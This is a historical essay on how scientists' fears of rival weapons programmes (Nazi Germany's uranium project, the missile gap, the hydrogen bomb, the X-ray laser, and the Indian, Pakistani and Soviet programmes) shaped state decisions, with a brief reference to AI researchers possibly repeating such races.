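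The German state responded much as the American one did, with a committee and some research money. When war broke out, the Army Ordnance Office took over a group of physicists known as the Uranium Club and put a junior official in charge. *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) cites an estimate that the whole wartime effort cost 10 million marks. The historian David Holloway mentions an estimate that about 1,000 people were involved in all (*David Holloway’s Interview*, Nuclear Museum, 2018).

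In December 1941, with the Russian campaign going badly, an order went out to stop research that would not produce results in time for the war. The army decided to hand the uranium work back to the civilian Reich Research Council. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, reviewed the work again in June 1942. He heard a talk by Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the Uranium Club, and asked him what money and resources a bomb would take. Heisenberg named a very small sum, and Speer decided that the physicists were not serious. He backed the V-2 rocket instead, which cost about 2 billion marks, some 200 times the uranium budget. Also in June 1942, Roosevelt approved the plan to pursue five routes to the bomb.

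Historians agree that no crash programme followed, but disagree about why. Speer had practical reasons, since he and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years and the arms industry was short of labour and raw materials. The dispute is about the physicists' role. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the German project, argues that they did as much as they could with the materials they had. In his account, the state gave a new weapon little priority while Germany seemed to be winning, and had no time to develop one afterwards. Popp and colleagues reply that Germany had no bomb project at all. The army's long report of February 1942 described plutonium as a powerful explosive in its introduction and conclusion, but its technical chapters record no work on it, and nobody in the Uranium Club studied how fast neutrons behave in uranium-235. In their view, Germany lacked above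 all an equivalent of the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, so officials had nothing on which to base a decision.

A third view, associated with the writer Thomas Powers, is that Heisenberg knew how to make a bomb and hid it. The best evidence on this comes from Farm Hall, the English country house where British intelligence interned ten German scientists in 1945 and secretly recorded them. When they heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg at first did not believe it, and he was confused about how much uranium a bomb needed. Bethe (2000) concluded in *The German Uranium Project* that Heisenberg could not calculate the critical mass and so had not worked on bombs during the war. About a week later, Heisenberg gave the other prisoners a lecture on the theory, which he had by then worked out. Evidently he could solve the problem but had not tried before, which does not fit well with either a determined attempt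 to build a bomb or a deliberate deception. Holloway leans towards a view in between, that Heisenberg was not eager to build a bomb and never made the effort to find out what it would take.

The Germans also did not think anyone was ahead of them. At Farm Hall they tried to remember signs of Allied interest and came up with letters from 1940, including one from an acquaintance who was separating isotopes at General Electric. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) takes this as good evidence that they had no specific intelligence about the American work. A German atomic bomb also seemed unnecessary after the quick defeat of France in 1940. Popp and colleagues calculate that Germany could not have enriched uranium on the American scale at any time in the war, but that a concentrated effort on plutonium, begun by about the middle of that year, might just have produced a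 few bombs by 1944.

### The Soviet Union: what the silence gave away

Szilard's pact came about a year late. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published their discovery of the element that decays into plutonium, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors and asked them to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists. The committee would circulate the sensitive ones privately and promise the authors publication later. Within weeks, American journals had stopped publishing fission research, without any government involvement.

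It is hard to say how much withholding results achieved. The Berkeley paper reached Germany, where physicists understood that it pointed to a new bomb material, but nothing came of it. Columbia held back a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Weart thought publishing it might have changed the war, because the Germans had wrongly rejected carbon for their reactors. Popp and colleagues now say the German measurement was correct for the impure graphite available there. The Germans might still have learned from the American figure that purer graphite was worth making.

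The censorship had an unintended effect in the Soviet Union. Georgy Flyorov had helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. By 1942 he was an air force lieutenant who spent his spare moments looking for new papers on uranium, according to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*. Journals that had published many papers on fission now carried none, and he correctly concluded that the work had become a military secret. After failing to interest his colleagues and the physicist Igor Kurchatov, he wrote to Stalin in April 1942 that the Soviet Union needed its own nuclear programme.

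A group of physicists in Kharkov had asked before him. In February 1941, Maslov made a last attempt on their behalf to win over the defence commissar (Maslov, 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*). According to the Wilson Center's *Conclusion on Proposal of Maslov and Spinel*, leading Soviet scientists did not believe that an atomic weapon was practical, and the state decided against a military programme.

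Soviet officials also had a good deal of intelligence from spies when Flyorov's letter arrived. The MAUD report reached Moscow in October 1941, the month in which Bush briefed Roosevelt on its findings, but the Soviet government did not act on it. German troops were closing in on the capital, and Lavrenti Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that the material was too good to be true and that the British had planted it. Intelligence about German work on a bomb then arrived by another route, and on 28 September 1942 Stalin signed a directive to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. A 1995 review in the New York Review of Books of Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb says it is "not clear" whether Flyorov's letter would have made any difference by itself. Officials consulted several scientists without showing them the intelligence, and the letter probably mattered mainly because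 Flyorov had reached the same conclusion from library research, which made the spies' reports more believable.

Moscow was therefore alarmed partly by a German project that amounted to very little and partly by a real project run by its allies. Neither created much urgency. Kurchatov, whom Stalin's officials put in charge, doubted that a bomb could be ready in time for the war. In 1944 he complained to Beria that the state of the uranium work was "completely unsatisfactory", and in May 1945 he and Beria asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory.

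Soviet leaders had known since 1941 that British scientists thought a bomb feasible, and later learned that the Americans were building one. But they treated it as a race only after the United States, which they no longer expected to remain an ally, bombed Hiroshima. Two weeks later, on 20 August 1945, Stalin set up a special committee under Beria, and Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* dates the high-priority industrial effort from that decision. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to spare no expense, although the country had lost some 26 million people in the war. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, a third of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

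### The missile gap

Twelve years later, American experts thought the United States was behind the Soviet Union. The Soviets tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a warhead between continents, in August 1957, and launched the satellite Sputnik in October. On 7 November an advisory panel gave President Dwight Eisenhower the Gaither Report, which warned of a "missile gap". Haydn Belfield recounts what followed in *Are you really in a race?*, using the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force.

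By Ellsberg's account, the Air Force and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) predicted several hundred Soviet ICBMs, perhaps as early as 1959 and almost certainly by 1960–61, with thousands to follow. The danger was that a surprise attack with a few hundred missiles could destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to strike back. Ellsberg and another young colleague did not join RAND's generous pension scheme, because they did not expect to live to collect it.

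In 1961, as Ellsberg remembers it, a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four ICBMs, all at a single site, against about forty American ones. Khrushchev had been bluffing when he boasted that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Ellsberg was most shaken that the Soviet Union could have built many more in the three years since its first test and had chosen not to. He had assumed that Soviet leaders were bent on conquest as Hitler had been, but they had passed up the only period in which such a force could have disarmed the United States.

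Officials classified the corrected estimate above top secret, so the public stayed afraid after the evidence had changed, and the build-up went on. The Army and the Navy had dissented from the high forecasts all along, but the Air Force, whose budget stood to gain from them, had not.

### Belfield's argument

Belfield argues that in both the German and missile cases, talented and well-meaning experts became convinced that they were racing a totalitarian enemy, so they called for an all-out national effort and then joined it. But Germany decided against a bomb programme in 1942, and the Soviet Union decided in 1958 not to build up its ICBMs, so neither was racing. He thinks the experts' advocacy mainly made dangerous weapons arrive sooner, by about five years for ICBMs, and he fears that AI researchers will repeat the mistake.

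The dates are the weakest part of the argument. Belfield's own timeline includes a failed American ICBM test in June 1957, months before Sputnik and the Gaither Report, and the first successful American ICBM flight in November 1958. Fear of a missile gap can explain why the United States built so many missiles so quickly, but hardly why it developed them. The forecasts came from the Air Force and the CIA, and RAND analysts amplified an error they could not check. That makes them less responsible than the physicists who argued for a bomb from their own calculations.

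The United States built the atomic bomb to counter a German programme that did not exist, and the bomb led Stalin to start a real one. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the help of spies, though more slowly. Two of them had calculated in 1941 that about 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough, using a method that Peierls had published after wondering whether he should. But the Soviet state had no reason to pay for a bomb until the United States bombed Hiroshima.

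### What the advocates could have known

Belfield concedes that the physicists were "arguably right, ex ante", that is, given what they knew when they decided. A reader of the essay went further and accused it of hindsight. In 1940 the sensible approach was to multiply the harm of Hitler getting the bomb first by the chance that he would, and compare the result with the harm of building one needlessly. By that measure even a small chance justified a great deal, and the chance did not look small. Germany had discovered fission, still had Heisenberg, and had taken control of Czech uranium and, from 1940, of the only large heavy-water plant in the world.

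The excuse gets weaker from 1942 onwards, because evidence was easy to get. Popp and colleagues note that German physicists published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war. Anyone who knew the field could see that the physicists a bomb project would need had time for other work. Soviet scientists drew that conclusion from a book on cosmic rays that Heisenberg edited. Peierls went through the German literature for the first few years of the war, found no sign of a crash programme and called his findings "reassuring". An August 1942 survey he wrote with Klaus Fuchs, later exposed as a Soviet spy, was similarly reassuring.

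A prudent intelligence officer could not have settled whether the race was real by reading German journals. When two of Heisenberg's co-workers openly published measurements on uranium in 1944, Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific head of the American bomb laboratory, warned a security officer that the Germans might be feigning ignorance. But the Americans probably never studied the German papers systematically, even though the answer bore on a $2 billion programme. Better information arrived late in 1944, but by then it made little difference to the work, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, resigned over it. Belfield's strongest point is his reply to the charge of hindsight. He accepts that starting was defensible in both cases, but objects that neither effort stopped once the truth was known.

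### How many races were real

Another reader complained that Belfield had picked two cases that support his view and mentioned contrary cases only in passing. Belfield agreed, saying he had meant to offer a cautionary tale and would like someone to do a proper count. The table below is only a start. It adds the bomber and biological weapons cases from his essay to those already described, and lists Soviet and American beliefs about each other after 1945 separately.

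| Period | Who was worried, and about whom | What they believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939–45 | Britain and the United States, about Germany | Germany might build an atomic bomb first | Germany never started a bomb programme |
| 1942 | Soviet Union, about Germany and its own allies | Both were working on a bomb in secret | True of the allies, barely true of Germany |
| 1945–49 | Soviet Union, about the United States | An American monopoly would shape the peace | The United States had the bomb and hoped to gain from it |
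| 1945–49 | United States, about the Soviet Union | A Soviet bomb was many years away | The first Soviet test came in August 1949 |
| 1954–57 | United States, about Soviet bombers | Hundreds of long-range bombers | About 30 of the main type in 1956, unable to reach the mainland United States |
| 1957–61 | United States, about Soviet missiles | Hundreds of ICBMs by 1960–61 | Four, by Ellsberg's account |
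| 1970s | Soviet Union, about American germ weapons | The United States would cheat on the 1972 ban | President Richard Nixon had ended the programme in 1969 |

In four of the seven cases the rival was doing far less than people feared. The cases are too few and too loosely chosen to give a rate, and they probably overrepresent false alarms, because a false alarm that leads to a huge arms programme is widely studied, while one that officials correctly ignored leaves little to study.

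American officials underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb, which is the best evidence that officials do not always exaggerate a rival's progress. They expected it to take about ten years, and it took four. By Soviet plans the bomb was late, since Kurchatov had first promised it for 1947. The New York Review notes that many Western scientists knew better than the generals and politicians, because they had met their Soviet colleagues before Stalin's purges cut off contact in 1937. General Groves relied instead on his belief that uranium was scarce. In December 1945 he claimed that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium, another possible nuclear fuel. In 1946 the Soviet Union found large uranium deposits in its own zone of Germany.

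## When scientists disagreed: the hydrogen bomb and the X-ray laser

The Soviet test of August 1949 came years earlier than American officials had expected. Truman (1949) assured the public on 23 September that the government had always taken the possibility into account. David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the nuclear programme, wrote in his diary that talk of having anticipated everything was "the bunk". Some physicists wanted to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, but most of the government's official scientific advisers wanted a promise never to build one.

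The proposed weapon, which physicists called the Super, would get its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei. A fission bomb would ignite its fuel, deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that costs little to separate. Once the fuel ignited, more deuterium would make a bigger explosion. But deuterium needs a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees, and by early 1944 physicists at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, feared that it would lose heat too fast to ignite. Tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen, ignites more easily, but reactors have to make it, using neutrons that could otherwise make plutonium.

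Edward Teller had worked on the Super since 1942 and spent nearly all of the last year of the war on it while his colleagues built fission bombs. After the war, the work almost stopped. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) cites Teller's tally that only three senior physicists worked on it between 1947 and 1949, for a combined eleven months. Six days before the first Soviet atomic test, Teller put it last on a list of topics for a weapons meeting.

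### Going around the advisers

Lewis Strauss, one of the AEC's five commissioners, made the first formal proposal. In a memorandum on 5 October, he urged his colleagues to make a "quantum jump", committing as much talent and money as the wartime project if necessary. He took the memorandum to Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, and sent it to the secretary of the National Security Council, who passed it to Truman. According to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman apparently first heard of the weapon at about this time. If so, he learned of it from an advocate, weeks before his official advisers met to discuss it.

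Ernest Lawrence and his Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez started campaigning independently. At Los Alamos, Teller and three others told them that the project had a good chance if there was plenty of tritium. On 10 October Lawrence and Alvarez met McMahon in Washington and told him that the Soviet Union might be ahead, and that for the first time they feared America could lose a war. They had no intelligence to support this, but reasoned that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa was a leading expert on light elements, and that the Soviet Union had every incentive to try something else if it couldn't match American output of fission bombs.

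A week later McMahon warned the AEC that there was "reason to fear" the Soviets had given the Super top priority. His November letter, *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to President Truman*, mentioned Kapitsa's expertise again. Truman could easily have taken two physicists' guess for evidence. But Kapitsa had sat on Beria's special committee for only a few months in 1945, before he quarrelled with Beria and left that December. He lost his institute the following year.

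The armed forces had not asked for the Super. When General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, met the advisers in late October, he thought its main value was "psychological". In November a Pentagon official admitted that analysts had not thought deeply about how to use it, though he expected them to get ideas once they had it. The New York Review of Books traces the first pressure for it to "scientific enthusiasts" and their political supporters.

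Isidor Rabi, one of the official advisers, later complained that the campaigners had defied the rules. According to Galison and Bernstein, the campaigners would have replied that Oppenheimer was lobbying too, that he had an official route to the top while they had to find their own, and that they never broke secrecy. That is a reasonable defence of their conduct, but the most powerful senator on nuclear matters had already made up his mind before the advisers wrote anything down.

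### The advisers' case

The AEC's General Advisory Committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, had nine members, mostly physicists and chemists. Eight of them met over the last weekend of October. General Advisory Committee (1949) recommended making more fissionable material, adapting atomic bombs for battlefield use and building a reactor to supply neutrons, but no member would endorse a high-priority effort on the Super. The members gave an "imaginative and concerted attack" a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but warned that only a full test could show whether a design worked.

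Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, signed a majority annex. They wrote that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide", that atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate against a Soviet Super, and that America should set an example by never making one. Conant, who had pressed for the atomic bomb in 1941, led the opposition. In a minority annex, Enrico Fermi and Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" but made renunciation conditional. They wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because a country would have to test the weapon and others would probably detect the test.

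Lee DuBridge, a physicist who signed the majority annex, put numbers on the military case against the Super in December. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so 1,000 times the energy flattens 1,000^⅔ = 100 times the area. He thought about thirty fission bombs could do the same job on any realistic target. Making a Super would mean giving up eight fission bombs, because it would use the fissionable material of four and its tritium would take enough reactor time to make four more. Allowing for further costs, he concluded that the Super was only two or three times cheaper for each square mile destroyed. Even by an opponent's estimate, the Super had a modest advantage.

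McMahon thought the advisers were contradicting themselves. He saw no reason to single out the Super for horror if it could do no more than existing bombs, and he argued that a weapon of a new order of destruction had to be militarily decisive. The advisers could answer that a bomb can be far more terrible without being much more useful if the enemy has few targets large enough for it. McMahon himself gave the areas of Moscow and Leningrad as about 120 and 110 square miles. His stronger argument was that nobody had protested when the AEC planned a Super for about 1958, and that the advisers now wanted to abandon it just when the Soviets had caught up.

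The advisers never properly explained why they had changed their position on the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer wrote on 21 October that it "would be folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon", nine days before he signed the call to renounce it. Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, reminded the president that some of the same scientists had recommended fusion research in June 1945. He also argued that a "government of atheists" would not give up the weapon on moral grounds.

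The commissioners split three to two against the Super. On 9 November, Lilienthal (1949) sent Truman their joint memorandum, *Development of a “Super” Bomb*. In it they conceded that the Russians could probably build one in about the time America would need, which weakened the majority's position. They also told Truman that several scientists had become "missionaries for the project" and that he should decide soon, because Congress was about to act. Two weeks later the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) said that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon alone.

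### Seven minutes in January

A senator accidentally mentioned the Super on television, and after the *Washington Post* reported it on 18 November, Truman forbade government employees and scientific advisers to discuss the weapon in public. He asked Lilienthal, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson to advise him on whether to develop it. Lilienthal was opposed and Johnson was in favour, so Acheson had the deciding voice. Acheson consulted Oppenheimer privately and afterwards asked how anyone could persuade a "paranoid adversary" to disarm by example.

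The three men met twice. On 31 January 1950 they unanimously recommended that Truman go ahead, though Lilienthal agreed reluctantly, and Truman approved the recommendation in a seven-minute meeting. By the usual account, he asked whether the Russians could build the bomb and, when his advisers said yes, replied that America had no choice. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) told the public that the AEC would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including this one.

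The advocates had the advantage because nobody could show that the Soviets would hold back, and a president who guessed wrong would have to explain why the enemy had the bigger bomb. The advisers were asking Truman to accept that risk to set a moral example whose effect nobody could measure. Galison and Bernstein think the outcome was "virtually inevitable" given Truman's own views and the pressure from Congress. They may well be right about January, but the previous August the weapon had no champion in the White House and little support in the Pentagon. The scientists' campaign probably explains why Truman faced the choice so soon, and why his options were an all-out effort or none.

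Many opponents blamed secrecy for their defeat, but polls provide only limited support for that explanation. In late January and early February, 73 per cent of respondents approved of the bomb and 18 per cent did not, although about half would have preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviets first.

Truman learned of Klaus Fuchs's espionage the day after he announced his decision, so it can't have been one of his reasons, though popular accounts often say it was. The case did help persuade him to sign a secret order on 10 March to prepare to produce the bomb, though nobody yet knew whether it would work.

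### A commitment without a design

Britain and the United States committed to the atomic bomb after scientists gave them an estimate, however optimistic, based on a mechanism that worked. The United States committed to the hydrogen bomb before scientists had such a mechanism. Los Alamos's *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) stated that as of August it was "still impossible to say" whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible or economically sensible.

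Calculations by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and by Fermi, who had gone back to help, then indicated that a fusion reaction in deuterium would die out. The estimated need for tritium kept rising, and in November the AEC's new chairman, Gordon Dean, told Congress that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 to 150 ordinary ones. Teller blamed a shortage of talent. Hans Bethe, among the best theorists in the country, had refused to join, and others followed his lead or Oppenheimer's. The outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950 did more than Teller's appeals to bring the holdouts back. Bethe agreed to consult, though he hoped the bomb would prove impossible.

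Early in 1951 Ulam proposed using one bomb to compress a separate store of fuel, and Teller worked out how X-rays from the first explosion could do this before the blast arrived. Compressed fuel burns much faster, so it can release its energy before it cools or flies apart. The National Security Archive's *Hydrogen Bomb Physicist's Book Runs Afoul of Energy Department* (2015) documents the continuing dispute over which of them had the key idea. Oppenheimer dropped his technical objections, and at his 1954 security hearing he recalled that the design was "technically so sweet" that one could not argue with it. On 1 November 1952 Los Alamos set off a device that exploded with the force of 10.4 million tons of TNT, about 700 times the Hiroshima bomb.

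By then Teller had left Los Alamos, which he thought too slow, and had campaigned for a second weapons laboratory. He again went around the people formally in charge. Dean objected, but Lawrence, McMahon's committee and the Air Force backed Teller, and the laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in September 1952. Its first two test devices, in 1953, largely failed, but Livermore became permanent, with its own interest in new weapons.

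The best evidence for Teller's side came from the Soviet Union. Soviet physicists had studied fusion weapons since the mid-1940s, and Andrei Sakharov joined a group working on one in 1948, more than a year before Truman's decision. They tested a bomb partly powered by fusion in August 1953 and a two-stage weapon like the American one in November 1955. An American promise not to build the bomb would very probably not have stopped them, so the majority's hope of leading by example looks unrealistic. But Lawrence and Alvarez were wrong to fear that the Soviets were ahead.

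Herbert York, Livermore's first director, later judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers' opposition had been basically correct. He argued that the United States could have waited, relied on its large stock of fission bombs, and caught up quickly if the Soviets tested first. His argument is persuasive about the military danger, but waiting would have been hard for a president facing an angry Congress. The Fermi–Rabi pledge would have avoided some of this difficulty, since a Soviet test would have released the United States from it. McMahon objected that detecting a test would come too late to be much use. Truman never proposed the pledge to Moscow, so it is impossible to say whether Stalin would have agreed.

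### A laser powered by a bomb

Thirty years later, Livermore was working on a weapon to destroy missiles in flight. The plan was to surround a nuclear bomb in space with thin rods, each aimed at a different missile. When the bomb went off, its X-rays would energise each rod, which would emit a narrow X-ray beam just before the explosion destroyed it. One design, Excalibur, carried up to fifty rods.

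Whether the beam could do any damage depended mainly on its brightness, the power it sent into a given angle. A beam that widens by one metre every 50 kilometres is 20 metres across when it reaches a missile 1,000 kilometres away. Halving that spread would make the beam four times as intense at the target. In 1984, Livermore's theorists proposed Super-Excalibur, with a brightness goal far higher than the one the laboratory had set for Excalibur.

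Teller had known Ronald Reagan since 1967, when Reagan visited Livermore as governor of California. He had recommended George Keyworth for the job of Reagan's science adviser. In September 1982 he met Reagan in the White House and asked for more support for the X-ray laser. On 23 March 1983 Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", which led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon nicknamed Star Wars. Teller was among the invited guests that night.

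Teller was one of several influences on Reagan's decision to pursue missile defence. Reagan had for years disliked relying on the threat of retaliation, a retired general named Daniel Graham was promoting non-nuclear interceptors, and in February 1983 the Joint Chiefs told the president that defence deserved more attention. A few White House officials wrote the passage on missile defence in secret, and Keyworth learned of it only days before the speech. The speech named no technology, and a bomb in orbit did not fit its aims well. Teller probably helped Reagan to believe that a defence was technically possible. He wrote his letters about the laser after the speech, so they can only have affected what followed.

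### The letters and the corrections

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined those letters in *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988). In December 1983, after a nuclear test of the laser, Teller wrote to Keyworth that three measured factors were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's nuclear design work, drafted a letter saying that the agreement was only qualitative and that critical experiments remained. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that he not send it, reasoning that Keyworth, a physicist, knew Teller to be a "technical optimist".

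A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser. He told Nitze that a single Super-Excalibur laser the size of an executive desk "could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force". No nuclear test of the concept had taken place. Woodruff drafted a reply to Nitze, estimating that reaching even Excalibur's brightness would cost about $150 million a year for several years, and a working weapon several billion dollars more. He called Teller's desk-sized device "not impossible, but very unlikely". Batzel stopped that letter too, objecting to its requests for money. Woodruff made his case to Nitze in person for about two hours but left nothing in writing, and he never reached McFarlane about it.

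He resigned his post in October 1985. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Probes Report That Teller Gave Misleading 'Star Wars' Data*, he said the laboratory had forced him out and reduced him to entry-level status after he complained. In 1987 the University of California, which ran Livermore, promised him a "suitable" job.

Some of the measurements were also wrong. Livermore's scientists began to question data from the underground tests, and GAO (1986) reported that they had reconfigured some instruments, though the auditors found no flaw in the instruments' design. In April 1985 Lowell Wood, Teller's close colleague, briefed the director of the Central Intelligence Agency using test results that Livermore had to correct that summer. Most of the scientists the auditors asked thought Wood's claim about the laser's energy had been technically correct given the uncorrected figures.

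The GAO's 1988 audit was more favorable to Teller than Woodruff had expected. It found that Livermore's official briefings contained claims similar to most of those Woodruff disputed. In January 1984 Woodruff himself had described two of Teller's three factors as being in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. The officials who received the letters and briefings told a government investigator that they had not felt misled. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989) reported that a congressman called the audit biased and demanded a retraction, which the GAO refused.

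These findings clear Teller of inventing a private version of the programme, but they are little evidence of whether the laser would work. The auditors used the laboratory's official statements as their standard without checking whether those statements were correct. The investigator, John Foster, was a former director of Livermore, and officials who could not judge the physics might not have known if they had been misled. In 1949 Truman at least had a written report against the Super from eminent scientists outside the campaign for it. Thirty-five years later the most informed sceptic worked for the same laboratory as the advocates, and his director decided which of his objections went out in writing. Secrecy kept most other physicists from checking the results.

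Teller's letters do not seem to have won the laser the funding he wanted. The Livermore timetables assumed budgets that, according to the GAO, "never materialized", and by 1986 the Pentagon had not accelerated the programme. SDI as a whole spent about $30 billion in its first decade, mostly on other technologies. The government abandoned the X-ray laser in the early 1990s without having produced a usable weapon. By 1987 Teller and Wood had moved on to Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small satellites that would ram missiles in flight. The government cancelled that plan too.

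## Scientists who asked for a state programme and then ran it

Teller's campaign for the hydrogen bomb led to a second weapons laboratory, but other people went on running the American nuclear programme. By contrast, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha asked his prime minister for an atomic energy commission in 1948 and chaired it until he died in 1966. Scientists in Pakistan, the Soviet Union and China also pressed for state programmes that gave them, or colleagues close to them, laboratories and money. Officials have reason to question advice from scientists who stand to run the programmes they recommend.

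### Bhabha's commission

Bhabha went to a charity before he went to the state. The Tata family controlled some of India's largest companies. Millennium Post reports that in September 1943 J. R. D. Tata, the head of the group, told Bhabha that the family's trusts would very likely respond to a concrete proposal. Choksi (1944), a member of the trust, advised him to make the request "personal".

On 12 March 1944, seventeen months before Hiroshima, Homi Bhabha wrote to the Sir Dorab Tata Trust to propose a physics institute in Bombay (*Letter from Homi Bhabha to Sir Dorab of Tata Trust*). He blamed the poor state of applied research in India on a shortage of people trained in pure research. He expected nuclear energy to be producing power in "a couple of decades", when India would "not have to look abroad for its experts" (quoted in The Week's *Remembering an Indian Prometheus*, 2018). He compared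 the plan to Germany's Kaiser Wilhelm institutes, which grew up around outstanding individuals, and the individual in Bombay was almost certainly going to be Bhabha himself. The Tata Institute of Fundamental Research opened in 1945 with Bhabha as its director.

No country had passed laws on nuclear research before the war, as Scroll.in notes, but the bomb made it a matter for governments. India's Constituent Assembly, which was also the parliament, debated secrecy and the control of nuclear minerals, and in April 1948 it passed the Atomic Energy Act, which created a state monopoly. On 26 April, Bhabha sent Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru a note on who should run the work. According to Eurasia Review's *Homi Bhabha*, he wanted a "very small and high powered body" of about three people, answerable to Nehru "without any intervening link". He ruled out the existing Board of Research on Atomic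 Energy because it could only advise and had 28 members. Najmi adds that he cited the need for secrecy.

Nehru set up the commission that August, less than four months later, with Bhabha as chair and two other scientists as members. Bhabha later secured for the commission "the powers of the Government of India, both administrative and financial", within the budget that Parliament approved.

Bhabha's advocacy probably did not cause the monopoly. Britain and the United States had already passed atomic energy laws, and a new state with its own nuclear minerals would very likely have done the same. He did influence the monopoly's form, a tiny body with no ministry above it. This allowed quick decisions but removed most of the people who might have questioned his forecasts. The forecast in his 1944 letter was half right. India opened its first nuclear power station 25 years later, in 1969, but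 an American company, General Electric, built it.

### Khan and the enrichment route

In May 1974 the organisation that Bhabha had founded tested a nuclear explosive. According to the Nuclear Museum, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist in the Netherlands, then wrote to Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto to offer his services.

Khan was valuable because of where he worked. In May 1972 he took a job at an Amsterdam engineering firm, according to a book extract published by Simon & Schuster. The firm was a contractor to the Dutch partner in URENCO, a consortium that enriched uranium with centrifuges. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, move towards the wall and leave the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas very little, so a plant feeds it through thousands of them.

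Bhutto began Pakistan's bomb programme in 1972, soon after India defeated Pakistan and East Pakistan broke away to become Bangladesh, though popular accounts often credit Khan with starting it. Pakistan was pursuing plutonium, for which it needed foreign help. Dawn reports that Bhutto raised $300 million from friendly Arab states, which was not enough, and that France was coming under American pressure. Khan offered a second route, uranium enrichment, and had seen the centrifuges working.

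The sources disagree about when Khan wrote his letter. Dawn dates it to autumn 1973, which would be too early for India's test to have prompted it, and says he landed in Karachi in December 1974. The Nuclear Museum says he wrote after the test, spent another year gathering information, and came home in December 1975. The 1974 arrival was probably a visit, and the later date fits better with the stolen centrifuge designs he brought. A Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison, but he won on appeal.

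Bhutto let him set up an enrichment laboratory at Kahuta, which later took Khan's name. From 1976 it was separate from the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, which had started the bomb work and kept designing its own weapon. The two organisations became rivals, so Khan's account should be treated with some caution. *A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program* (Aftergood, 2009) summarises a television interview in which Khan dated the first enrichment to 6 April 1978 and the production of 90 per cent uranium-235 to early 1983. His Arab News article, *The road to Pakistan's uranium enrichment*, describes "cold tests", in which his team exploded a complete device with depleted uranium in place of the enriched core. Khan also said in the interview that he wrote to General Zia-ul-Haq, by then Pakistan's ruler, on 10 December 1984 to say that Pakistan could set off a weapon at a week's notice.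 Ten years after offering his services, he was pressing a second leader to use what he had built. Zia did not order a test, and Pakistan first tested a weapon in 1998.

The American records in the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* confirm that the centrifuge plant was real and show the Carter administration realising that export controls could not stop Pakistan's secret purchases. Khan delivered the enrichment he had promised, but he also became what Aftergood calls an "infamous proliferator", selling designs and technology abroad. His laboratory answered to very few people, which helped it buy parts in secret and probably helped him sell them too.

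### Ovchinnikov offers a weapon

Soviet biology was weak when the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov began his rise. For decades the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had persuaded Stalin and then Nikita Khrushchev to suppress genetics in favour of his own false theories. Lysenko lost his influence in 1964, but in the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology, let alone genetic engineering, the new technique of moving genes from one organism into another.

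*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives the fullest account of Ovchinnikov's advocacy. Ovchinnikov joined the Communist Party at 28 and became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, in his mid-thirties. In the early 1970s he was one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. In 1970 or early 1971 he reportedly wrote to the party's Central Committee that the country needed genetic engineering to make biological weapons, and that this would take a long commitment like the one it had made to the atomic bomb.

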